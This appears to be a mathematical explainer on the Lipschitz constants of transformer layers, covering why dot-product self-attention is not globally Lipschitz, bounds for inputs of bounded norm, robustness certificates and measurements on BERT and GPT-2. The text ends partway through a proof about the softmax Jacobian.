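# Lipschitz properties of self-attention and other transformer components

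## What does it mean for a transformer layer to be Lipschitz?

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest multiple that works for every pair of inputs is the function's Lipschitz constant. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician who wanted to know when a differential equation has exactly one solution (Brau, Piras et al., 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). A neural network is also a function, for example from an image or a text to a list of scores, and its Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change in the input can change those scores. This limit matters for adversarial examples (inputs altered very slightly to make a network err), stable training, and networks that have to be invertible.

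Transformers are the networks used in today's language models and much of computer vision. They stack a few kinds of layer many times, and only some of those kinds have a Lipschitz constant.

### The constant, a bound, and the local constant

In symbols, following Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest K such that

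‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where the double bars stand for some way of measuring length. Take tanh, the S-shaped curve that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so its constant is 1. Now take x². Its slope is 2x, a perfectly finite number at every point, and yet the function has no Lipschitz constant: going from 1,000 to 1,001 raises the output by 2,001, and starting further out makes it worse. The slopes need a common ceiling. If x can only range between −5 and 5 there is one, and the constant is 10.

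A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. The constant of tanh is 1, so 1 is a bound, and so is 7. Nearly every figure published for a whole network is a bound rather than the exact constant. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain feed-forward networks, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss*, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. A very large bound may therefore come from a very sensitive network or from a crude proof, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

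The local Lipschitz constant describes a function at a single point. For tanh at x = 10, it is about 0.000000008, although the constant of the whole function is 1. When a function has many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. The local constant is then the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

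On an open convex set, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum (least upper bound) of the local constants. If you move from x to y in a straight line, each short step changes the output by at most the supremum times the step's length, and these lengths add up to the distance between x and y. Convexity guarantees that the line stays inside the set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) requires convexity, but *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) requires only a connected set, which is not enough. For example, take the angle around the centre as a function on a thin ring of radius 1 with a narrow slit through it. Its slope is about 1 everywhere, but two points on either side of the slit are very close together and their angles differ by almost a full turn, so the Lipschitz constant is much larger than 1. The mistake does no harm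 in that paper, because it applies the rule to balls, which are convex.

The rule also works in reverse. Whoever finds inputs at which the Jacobian's norm grows without limit has proved that no Lipschitz constant exists.

### What a transformer block computes

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and usually small patches in images. Each token enters as a vector of d numbers, and the n vectors form the rows x₁ to xₙ of a matrix X. The number n is the sequence length.

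The attention layer mixes information between tokens. It multiplies each token by three learned weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The attention score for a pair of tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √k, where k is the length of the query vectors. Since queries and keys are both just tokens times a matrix, their two weight matrices can merge into one score matrix, A = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √k, and the score becomes xᵢ A xⱼᵀ. The softmax then turns the n scores of token i into attention weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights fill row i of a matrix P, whose entries are never negative and whose rows each sum to 1. The output for token i is the average of all tokens under those weights, times the value matrix V. For the whole sequence:

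P = softmax(X A Xᵀ), f(X) = P X V.

Castin and colleagues use the same letters but write tokens as columns, which transposes A and V but leaves their spectral norms unchanged. In models that generate text, a mask limits each token's average to that token and the ones before it.

Everything so far describes one head. An attention layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own A and V, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Castin and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, that has d = 768 and 12 heads, so each head works with vectors of 64 numbers.

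The feed-forward layer follows attention and handles each token separately. It multiplies the token vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as GeLU to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both the attention and feed-forward layers are combined with layer normalization and a residual connection. Layer normalization subtracts from each token vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, rescales the vector without subtracting the mean or adding a shift. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + f(x). Most current transformers use pre-norm, which normalizes the input first, giving x + f(norm(x)), whereas the original design normalized after the addition. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer, each with its normalization and residual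 connection, make up one block.

Normalization limits the Euclidean length of the token vectors entering attention, and the token radius R is an upper bound on that length. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalized token has length √d, which is 27.7 for d = 768. Castin and colleagues report the same length for the tokens of a randomly initialized GPT-2. In two pretrained versions of BERT, the average lengths were 15.5 and 21.5. So when a theorem about attention contains R⁴, R is in the tens.

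### How far apart are two sequences?

To compare a change in output with a change in input, we need a distance between two matrices of tokens. Castin and colleagues use the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries across all tokens. An alternative is the largest change in any single token. If each of 100 tokens moves by 0.1, the Frobenius distance is 1 and the largest single change is 0.1. If only one token moves by 0.1, both are 0.1.

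The choice of norm can change a layer's Lipschitz constant by a factor of √n in either direction, where n is the number of tokens. Consider a layer that copies the first token into all n positions. Moving that token by 0.1 moves every output by 0.1, so the constant is 1 if we measure the largest change in any single token. In the Frobenius norm it is √n, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens. Attention behaves almost like this layer when every token puts nearly all its weight on the same token. The reverse happens in a layer that adds up all tokens, divides by √n and writes the result into one position. Its constant is 1 in the Frobenius norm and √n if we measure the largest single-token change.

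A Lipschitz constant is nearly meaningless without its norm, and constants in different norms can't be ranked together. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds for the same redesigned attention layer, whose scores are negative squared distances. The bound grows like log n when changes are measured by the largest change in any single number, and like √n log n when they are measured by Euclidean length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses a third norm, the largest root-mean-square size of any token, which is the token's Euclidean length divided by √d. Under this norm, a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 has norm 1 when its spectral norm is 2.

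### Combining layers

Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant relies mainly on two rules. If a function with constant L₁ is followed by one with constant L₂, their composition has a constant of at most L₁ × L₂. If both functions take the same input and the network adds their outputs, the sum has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives short proofs of both rules and also shows that applying a map separately to each block of the input gives the same constant as applying it to one block.

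Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the feed-forward layer's two matrices and its GeLU gives a bound for the layer. In Euclidean length, a matrix's constant is its spectral norm, and GeLU's is its steepest slope, 1.1289. If the matrices have spectral norms of 3 and 2, the layer's constant is at most 3 × 1.1289 × 2, or about 6.8, both for one token and for the whole sequence. The residual connection adds the identity function, whose constant is 1, and raises the bound to about 7.8.

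These are upper bounds, and they can be very loose. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the multiplication rule gives 100. The addition rule can also be loose. If f(x) = −x/2, then x + f(x) has constant 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. In practice, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer bound for a small, conventionally trained image classifier was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. Their estimate was the largest gradient found by a search, so the real ratio may be somewhat smaller. The ratio fell to 1.4 when they trained the same network to keep its bound low relative to its margins, so the looseness of the product depends a good deal on how the network is trained.

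There is no corresponding rule for multiplying two outputs together. For example, x² is the product of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1, but it has no Lipschitz constant itself. Attention also involves such products. It computes scores by multiplying tokens by tokens, then multiplies X by P, which itself depends on X. The softmax alone has a constant of ½, according to Luo and colleagues, who correct a figure of 1 in earlier papers. But Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention as a whole has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

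### From a constant to a certificate

Suppose a classifier assigns a score to each class and picks the highest. These are the raw scores, before any final softmax. The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the scores as a whole are L-Lipschitz in Euclidean norm, no disturbance of the input smaller than

M / (√2 L)

can change the predicted class. That distance is a certified radius.

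The proof starts with an input perturbation of length ε, which changes the vector of scores by some v of length at most Lε. The gap between the winning class's score and a rival's shrinks by at most |v₁| + |v₂|, where v₁ and v₂ are the changes in those two scores. For a v of given length, this sum is largest when v₁ and v₂ are equal in size and all other entries are zero, which makes it √2 times the length. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 Lε, and the winning class keeps the highest score as long as this is less than M.

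With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2 / (√2 × 10), or about 0.14. An input change of that size can move the scores by at most 1.41 in Euclidean distance. In the worst case, the top score falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1, which closes the gap. The factor √2 is specific to Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues show that the factor is 2 when changes in the input and the scores are both measured by the largest change in any single number. L must then be the Lipschitz constant in that norm.

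L must hold along the whole path from the original input to the perturbed one, so the local constant at the original input is not enough. For example, tanh is almost flat at 10, but a large enough step to the left reaches its steep part. A local certificate therefore needs the largest local constant over an entire neighbourhood, which is much harder to compute than the constant at a single point.

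The radius is also only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' conventionally trained classifier, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Their margin-aware training raised the median certified radius to 1.02. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a large radius guarantees that it stays wrong for every similar image.

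### Why "1-Lipschitz" means little on its own

Dividing all the scores of the classifier with L = 10 by 10 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions, because the highest score stays the highest. The margin shrinks along with the constant, from 2 to 0.2, so the certified radius is still 0.2 / √2 ≈ 0.14. Béthune and colleagues use this rescaling to answer the complaint that 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to classify well. Any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can be rescaled into a 1-Lipschitz one with the same accuracy and the same weaknesses.

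Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the margin to L. A small L is not enough by itself, and neither is a large margin, since a steep function can lose a large margin over a short distance. Rescaling the scores does change their softmax probabilities. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the winner gets 88%, but dividing the scores by 10 reduces that to 55%. Rescaling therefore affects training on those probabilities, and Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to people leaving the scale of the loss function at its default.

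Dividing by the Lipschitz constant L works only if L is finite. The feed-forward and convolutional networks that Béthune and colleagues consider always have a finite L, even if its value is unknown. A transformer with ordinary dot-product attention is not guaranteed to have one unless the inputs to its attention layers are bounded.

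## Why is dot-product self-attention not globally Lipschitz?

Kim and colleagues (preprint 2020, ICML 2021) proved that multi-head dot-product attention, as a function on all sequences of n real vectors, is not Lipschitz in any p-norm. The p-norms are a family of length measures that includes the sum of absolute entries (p = 1), Euclidean length (p = 2) and the largest absolute entry (p = ∞).

### The proof for one-dimensional tokens

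The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The score matrix A is then also a number, a, and the value matrix can be left out, because multiplying by a fixed number changes the slope only by that factor. The output for token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(a xᵢ xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a xᵢ xₖ).

This is a weighted mean of the tokens. Now move xᵢ a little and hold the other tokens still. The scores change, so the weights change too. If the score of token j rises at rate rⱼ, the softmax changes its weight at rate Pᵢⱼ (rⱼ − r̄), where r̄ is the mean of all the rates under the current weights. In other words, a token gains weight only if its score rises faster than average. (This is the softmax Jacobian, diag(p) − p pᵀ, written out for one entry.)

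As a query, xᵢ multiplies every token, so the score of token j rises at rate a xⱼ. The weighted mean therefore moves at rate

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (a xⱼ − a fᵢ) xⱼ = a (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ² − fᵢ²) = a Varᵢ,

where Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights of token i. Two smaller effects come on top. Token i is one of the values in the mean, which adds Pᵢᵢ, and it's also the key in its own score a xᵢ², which adds a third term:

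∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = Pᵢᵢ + a Varᵢ + a Pᵢᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ − fᵢ).

When xᵢ = 0, every score in row i is a × 0 × xⱼ = 0, so every weight is 1/n, whatever the other tokens are. The third term of the slope vanishes, leaving 1/n plus a times the unweighted variance of the tokens. Spreading the other tokens further apart raises this variance without limit, so the slope is unbounded and dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

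If even one entry of the Jacobian is unbounded, self-attention is not globally Lipschitz in any p-norm. Changing one input entry by ε is a change of length ε in every p-norm, and the resulting output change is at least as long as the change in any one output entry.

For tokens with d entries, Kim and colleagues follow the same steps. The variance becomes the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights, multiplied by the score matrix, and the entries of this product are also unbounded. The conclusion also holds for masked attention, because the last token still averages over the whole sequence, so the same argument works with the zero token in last place.

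The theorem assumes that the query, key, value and output matrices are all non-zero, which is not quite sufficient. Two non-zero matrices can have a product of zero, and if W_Q W_Kᵀ = 0, every score is 0, so attention returns the plain average of the sequence and the layer is linear. Two heads could also cancel exactly in the output. Attention is also Lipschitz on a sequence of one token, since the only weight is always 1. Trained weights are extremely unlikely to cancel exactly in these ways, so the exceptions make no practical difference.

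### A worked example

Take a = 1 and the three tokens 0, t and −t. The first token gives each of them a weight of 1/3, so its output is 0. The variance is (0 + t² + t²)/3 = 2t²/3, so the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is 2t²/3 + 1/3. The last column of the table shows the effect of moving the first token from 0 to 0.01.

| t | Slope at 0 | First output after the move |
|---|---|---|
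| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

With t = 100, a step of 0.01 changes the second token's score from 0 to 1 and the third's from 0 to −1. The weights change from one third each to about 0.67 for the token at 100 and 0.09 for the token at −100, so the weighted average rises to 57.5.

The jump soon ends because an average never leaves the range of the numbers it averages. By the time the first token reaches 0.05, its output is 99.3 and can barely rise further. The height of the steep stretch grows like t and its width shrinks like 1/t, so its slope grows like t². Attention can therefore lose its Lipschitz constant without producing large outputs, because a very small change in the input can switch the output between distant tokens.

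### Where the two factors of t come from

Softmax is Lipschitz, so self-attention fails to be globally Lipschitz because of the products before and after it. Moving the first token by ε changes its score with the token at t by εt, which gives one factor of t. The resulting weights then multiply values of size t, which gives a second factor.

Removing only one of the factors doesn't make the layer globally Lipschitz. If the layer keeps its dot-product scores but clips every value to the range from −1 to 1, the slope in the example falls to 2t/3 + 1/3 for t of at least 1, which is still unbounded.

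Now suppose instead that the scores involve no products. Give each token two coordinates, use the first directly as its score and the second as its value, and take the tokens (0, t) and (0, −t). Each has a weight of ½. Raising the first token's score by a small ε shifts the weights to about ½ + ε/4 and ½ − ε/4, and the output moves by εt/2. Again the slope grows with t. When the scores are Lipschitz in the tokens and the values are bounded, both factors are under control, and a layer with a fixed number of tokens does have a constant. (The L2 attention that Kim and colleagues propose keeps unbounded values, but it makes the weights of distant tokens shrink faster than their values grow.)

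### Bias terms don't help, but bounded inputs do

Kim and colleagues show that adding bias vectors to the queries and keys generally does not make dot-product self-attention globally Lipschitz. The proof without biases relies on a token at exactly zero, which gives zero scores and therefore uniform attention weights. With a query bias, the query becomes xᵢW_Q + b, and the attention weights are uniform wherever it is zero. When W_Q has full rank, as almost every matrix does, some token makes the query zero. In one dimension, with a query weight w, that token moves from 0 to −b/w. A bias on the keys doesn't change the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which leaves the softmax unchanged.

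Dot-product self-attention is Lipschitz when its inputs are restricted to a bounded set. The attention formula is smooth, so its Jacobian varies continuously with the tokens, and the Jacobian's norm has a maximum on any closed and bounded set. The maximum over the set's convex hull, which is also closed and bounded, is a Lipschitz bound for attention on the set. In the example, if t is at most 10, the slope at zero is at most 67.

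Kim and colleagues mention this approach and explain why they don't take it. Proving that a constant exists doesn't show how large it is, and a huge constant is of little use. The inputs to each layer also depend on the weights of earlier layers, so each layer has its own bounded set. Forcing all the inputs into one fixed range with a squashing function such as a sigmoid could make gradients vanish during training. These objections were fair for a stack of attention layers alone, but in an actual transformer, normalization already bounds the inputs, and Castin and colleagues note that this bound depends only on the normalization's own parameters.

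### The early results that attention is Lipschitz

In July 2020, only weeks after the preprint by Kim and colleagues, a second paper seemed to prove the opposite. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, announced that attention is Lipschitz, and their introduction displays the inequality

‖Attention(q₁, K, V) − Attention(q₂, K, V)‖ ≤ constant × ‖q₁ − q₂‖,

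where K and V are here the collections of keys and values.

Their approach treats a sequence as a probability distribution with mass 1/n on each token, so attention maps one distribution to another. They compare distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of mass multiplied by distance moved needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. Unlike Jacobians, this method can compare sequences of different lengths, such as a sentence and the same sentence with one word removed.

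The proof splits attention into three steps: reweighting the keys, looking up their values, and averaging. It bounds each step and multiplies the bounds. Write G(x, y) for the exponential of the score between x and y. The bound is

d × K_ℓ × 2(L₁ + L₂) D / ε,

where d is the number of entries in a token and K_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from keys to values. L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of G in its two arguments, D is the diameter of the set that contains all tokens, and ε is the smallest value that G takes on that set.

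The theorem requires the set of tokens to be compact, which here means closed and bounded, and ε to be positive. Dot-product attention over all real numbers meets none of the bound's requirements, because the diameter is infinite, G = exp(a x y) comes arbitrarily close to zero when the score is very negative, and its slope is unbounded. The two theorems are therefore consistent, since a constant exists on every bounded set but no single constant works for all of them. The inequality in the introduction also holds the keys and values fixed, whereas the slopes in the example above grow because the keys and values move further and further out.

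Using Wasserstein distance does not reconcile the results. If the first of the tokens 0, t and −t moves by a tiny step, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs is a third of that step. The first output's movement is also divided by three, so the ratio of output change to input change still grows like t². Vuckovic and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They cite the theorem of Kim and colleagues in the same paper, and over unbounded tokens they prove a bound only for a Gaussian kernel, whose scores are negative squared distances. Their reworked version, *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021), shows that the boundedness assumption is necessary in general, with dot-product attention as the counterexample.

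The bound is too weak to be a useful numerical estimate for sequences of realistic length. For one-dimensional tokens between −R and R, with a = 1 and values equal to the tokens, it equals 8R² exp(2R²), which is about 59 for R = 1 and 6 × 10⁸⁹ for R = 10. Some of this growth is unavoidable. Castin and colleagues later showed that a bound covering any number of tokens, as this one does, must grow exponentially in R².

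Earlier work had found that language models often complete both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". Vuckovic and colleagues suggest that attention may be too smooth, so that adding "not" barely changes the representations the model uses for its prediction. They leave testing this to others, and their theorem gives it little support, because a bound this large permits almost any change in the output. This line of work also inspired a lemma in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), in which a specified class of attention operators is Lipschitz jointly in the query and the distribution of tokens.

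### What follows for a real transformer

Kim and colleagues conclude from their theorem that training may become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large. They also conclude that standard attention is unsuitable for methods that require a Lipschitz network, such as residual networks that have to be invertible. When they adjusted the input to a trained dot-product attention layer to make the norm of the Jacobian as large as possible, the norm kept rising. This fits the theorem, but the search could use any input, including inputs that no text or image would produce at that layer.

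The proof needs one token at zero and others arbitrarily far away, but normalization, before its learned scale and shift, gives every token practically the same length. A milder version of the problem remains. If a token's query is perpendicular to all the keys, its scores are all zero and its weights are uniform, however long the token is. The slope then depends on how widely the tokens are spread, and normalization limits that spread but doesn't eliminate it. The theorem doesn't cover how large the slope can get when inputs are bounded.

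The theorem also does not show that transformers are easy to attack. Suppose a classifier takes one number x and gives its two classes the scores x³ and −x³. These scores have no global Lipschitz constant, but they produce the same decisions as the scores x and −x, which do have one. In both cases, an attacker has to move the input by |x| to change the answer. The cubic scores are steep only far from the boundary, where the margin is large. Without a global constant, robustness certificates cannot use a single L for all inputs, but local certificates are still possible because dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on every bounded neighbourhood.

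## How sensitive is attention when its inputs are bounded?

Dot-product attention is Lipschitz if every token has norm at most R. In a real transformer, the normalization layers provide this bound. Castin and colleagues (ICML 2024) worked out how large the Lipschitz constant can get in terms of R, the sequence length n, and the spectral norms ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ of the score and value matrices. Distances between sequences here are Frobenius distances.

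Attention's sensitivity depends on ‖A‖ and R mainly through the product S = ‖A‖R². An attention score is xᵢ A xⱼᵀ, and both token vectors have norm at most R, so the score's absolute value is at most S.

### Where the bound comes from

If every token moves by a small vector, the output for token i changes for three reasons, which match the three terms of the one-dimensional slope in the previous section. The values it averages change, its own query changes, and the keys change. The query and key changes each alter the scores in row i.

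The effect of the query doesn't grow with n, because each token is the query of only one row. The size of this effect depends on the covariance matrix of the tokens, weighted by that row's attention weights. For points inside a ball of radius R, the covariance matrix has spectral norm at most R², so the effect is at most ‖V‖S per unit of movement.

Attention's sensitivity depends on sequence length through the values. If every token puts all its attention on token 1, every output equals token 1 times V. When V is the identity, this is the copying layer described earlier, whose Lipschitz constant in the Frobenius norm is √n because a change to token 1 changes all n outputs by the same amount.

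In less extreme cases, what counts is how much attention the most popular token receives. Let c be the largest column sum of P, that is, the largest total attention that any one token gets from all rows together. The n rows each sum to 1, so the average column sum is 1 and c lies between 1 and n. The values then contribute at most ‖V‖√c. The keys contribute at most ‖V‖S√c, because a key matters only in rows that give it some weight. Adding up the three effects gives

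local Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖V‖ (√c + S√c + S).

Castin and colleagues use the same three effects but replace c by its worst value, n, and combine the parts with a slightly cruder inequality. Their theorem for tokens within radius R is

Lip ≤ √3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)^(1/2).

The factor of 4 in 4n + 1 looks like a slip, since both the proof and the theorem for masked attention give n + 1. The published bound is still valid, but it is up to twice as large as the proof requires. Both versions grow like √n for a fixed radius R and like R² for a fixed length n.

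A variant in their appendix shows that long tokens are less of a problem when they lie close together. In it, S gives way to ρr, where r is the largest distance between two tokens and ρ is a limit on the length of any token after multiplication by A or by its transpose. (The appendix imposes this limit on only one of the two products, which is not enough to control the effect of the query.)

### Can real inputs reach √n?

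To show that the growth in n is real, Castin and colleagues constructed inputs on which nearly all attention goes to one token. A one-dimensional version has A = V = 1, a first token at 10 and 100 other tokens at 5. Each token at 5 has a score of 50 with the first token and 25 with each of the others. After exponentiation, this difference of 25 gives the first token all but about a billionth of the weight, even with 100 other tokens. If the first token moves by 0.01, all 101 outputs move by almost exactly 0.01, so the layer multiplies the size of the change by about √101, or roughly 10.

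With more dimensions, the tokens lie along an eigenvector of A. When the eigenvalue is positive, one token has length R and the rest have length R/2 in the same direction. When it is negative, one token lies at distance R on one side of the origin and the rest at distance R on the other side. For V equal to the identity, this gives the lower bound

Lip ≥ √(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−2γR²)),

where γ is the larger of two numbers: minus the smallest real eigenvalue of A, and an eighth of the largest. As long as n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²), the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2.

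The condition on n is needed because the favoured token has to outweigh the other n − 1 tokens. It always holds in practice, since Castin and colleagues report γR² on the order of 100 to 1,000 for pretrained BERT and GPT-2 on real text, so the lower bound would weaken only beyond e²⁰⁰ tokens, an 87-digit number.

Since γ can't exceed ‖A‖, S must be at least about 100 in these models as well. The upper bound contains a factor of S that the lower bound lacks, so for 100 tokens these measurements give an upper bound of about 1,700 and a lower bound of about 5.

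The factor S is not just an artefact of the proof, though. Let A and V be two-dimensional identity matrices, with 100 tokens at (10, 0) and a single outlier at (10.46, 10). Each of the 100 tokens has a score of 104.6 with the outlier and 100 with every token in its own cluster. Since e^4.6 is about 100, the outlier gets about as much weight as the whole cluster, or half the attention. If the outlier moves 0.01 to the right, its score rises by 0.1 and its weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. Because the outlier sits 10 units above the cluster, each of the 100 outputs moves up by about 0.25. The combined change in these outputs has a Euclidean norm of about 2.5, which is 250 times the change in the input.

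Here R² is about 209, and the upper bound with n + 1 is about 3,660. This bound is at most 15 times a slope that attention attains.

### A ceiling for very long sequences

For fixed S, the Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n grows. Every score lies between −S and S, so each token receives at most e^(2S)/n of the weight in any row. The total attention it receives over all n rows is then at most e^(2S).

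Castin and colleagues state a bound without n, which they derive from earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues:

Lip ≤ ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

Its proof treats the sequence as a probability distribution, as Vuckovic and colleagues did, but uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances. The exponential comes from the softmax, because exponentiated scores can be as large as e^S, while their average, which the softmax divides by, can be as small as e^(−S).

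The table gives the bounds for ‖V‖ = 1.

| S = ‖A‖R² | n | Published bound (4n + 1) | Bound from the proof (n + 1) | Bound without n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 387 | 245 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 347 | 175 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 100 | 3,468 | 1,741 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

With S = 1, the bound that doesn't depend on n becomes smaller than the √n bound at about 145 tokens. With S = 10, this happens at about 7 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Trained language models have even larger values of S, so only the √n bound is useful for them.

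Any bound that covers every sequence length must grow exponentially in γR². Castin and colleagues prove that when n is near exp(2γR²), the Lipschitz constant reaches roughly (γR²/2) exp(γR²). As before, the inputs that produce this growth have one token opposite a very large cluster. The factor exp(γR²) is about √n at that length.

But the exponent in their upper bound can be halved. Putting c ≤ e^(2S) into the sum of the three effects gives ‖V‖ ((1 + S) e^S + S). For S = 1, this lowers the bound from 30 to 6.4. At S = 100 the bound is still about 10⁴⁵, so the improvement makes no practical difference.

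### Large tokens and near ties

The R² in the bounds depends on particular inputs, and Castin and colleagues also study typical sequences as their tokens grow. When all n tokens of such a sequence are multiplied by R, the differences between scores grow like R², so as R increases, the highest-scoring token in each row ends up with all the weight. Small changes to the scores then no longer affect the output, because the same token still has the highest score. Only the effect of the values remains, and the local Lipschitz constant approaches a limit of at most ‖V‖√n. If no token has the highest score in more than m rows, the limit is at most ‖V‖√m.

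This holds for all arrangements except those in which two tokens tie for the highest score in some row. Such arrangements have measure zero, so randomly chosen tokens form one with probability zero. The zero token from the previous section produces such a tie because all its scores are 0, and the slope there grows like R².

At a finite radius, the exception matters more than "measure zero" suggests, because a near tie is enough to make attention steep. If the two highest scores in a row are 100 and 99, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and a small change in either score still shifts the output. The outlier at (10.46, 10) also depends on a near tie, between one token and a whole cluster. Castin and colleagues call the limit an oversimplified model of attention because rows of real attention matrices tend to have several sizeable weights.

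### Masks and multiple heads

Masking changes these results very little. Castin and colleagues prove the √n bound for masked attention with n + 1 in place of n, and their bounds for very long sequences and for large tokens stay the same. The examples with one popular token also still hold with masking if that token comes first, because every later token can attend to it.

Masking makes attention depend on token order, so the proof for very long masked sequences needs a different distance. This distance assigns each token a position between 0 and 1 and compares only tokens at the same position. Unlike the bound for unmasked attention, the resulting bound doesn't apply to pairs of sequences with different lengths.

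For multi-head attention, Castin and colleagues use a rule from Kim and colleagues, which multiplies each head's Lipschitz constant by the spectral norm of its part of the output matrix and adds the results. This assumes that all heads are most sensitive to the same input change and shift the output in the same direction. Castin and colleagues leave a finer analysis to later work.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

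These theorems all concern the worst case. To test ordinary text, Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of whole multi-head attention layers in GPT-2 and in BERT, which they ran with and without a mask. They took passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they cut 10 separate sequences, ran the model, and recorded the attention layer's input vectors.

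For a self-attention layer with 100 tokens of 768 dimensions each, the Jacobian has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or almost 6 billion entries. Power iteration can estimate its spectral norm without computing the full matrix. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Automatic differentiation computes both products without building the matrix. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, and the factor by which its length grows in each round, before rescaling, approaches the square of the spectral norm.

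On real text, the local constant of BERT and of a randomly initialized GPT-2 grew roughly like n^(1/4). At that rate, going from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by about 1.8, compared with 3.2 for growth like √n. The reason may be that the largest column sum, which is the total attention received by the token that receives the most attention, grows like √n, but the experiments did not track column sums.

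Gradient ascent had worked poorly for finding inputs with a large local Lipschitz constant. They then fed the same layers inputs built like those in the lower-bound proof, with one distinguished token and many identical ones. On these inputs, the constant did grow like √n. For the two BERT models, the constructed tokens had about the same length as real ones. The randomly initialized GPT-2 needed tokens of length 100 instead of its usual 27.7, because the growth was slower than √n at smaller lengths.

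The constructed inputs go directly into an attention layer, and the experiment doesn't show that any text would produce them. When the construction uses a positive eigenvalue, one token vector is also twice as long as the others, whereas normalization without its learned scale and shift makes all token vectors the same length.

In pretrained GPT-2, however, the local constant could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, because longer text changed both n and R in this model. The average magnitude of the token vectors after normalization varied with sequence length, which Castin and colleagues attribute to the model's learned position vectors. The measurements stop at 100 tokens, so they are weak evidence about growth over thousands of tokens.

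For vision transformers, where n is fixed, Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the attention output by the √n bound to make the layer 1-Lipschitz. If S were about 100, as it is in the language models, the output for 196 image patches would be divided by about 2,400, leaving very little of it.

### How attention weights affect the softmax

Two sequences with the same n and R can have very different local Lipschitz constants. Much of the difference depends on how the attention weights are spread, because a small change in the scores changes the softmax output substantially at some weights and barely at others.

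For one row of weights p, the softmax Jacobian is diag(p) − p pᵀ. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, which they revised in 2026, show that its spectral norm σ satisfies

p₂ ≤ σ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row.

The upper bound has a short proof. Let y be the change in scores that the Jacobian stretches most, and let m = Σ pᵢyᵢ be its average under the weights. Moving the scores along y changes weight i at rate pᵢ(yᵢ − m), which equals σyᵢ because y is an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ. These rates sum to zero because the weights always sum to 1, so the entries of y also sum to zero whenever σ is positive.

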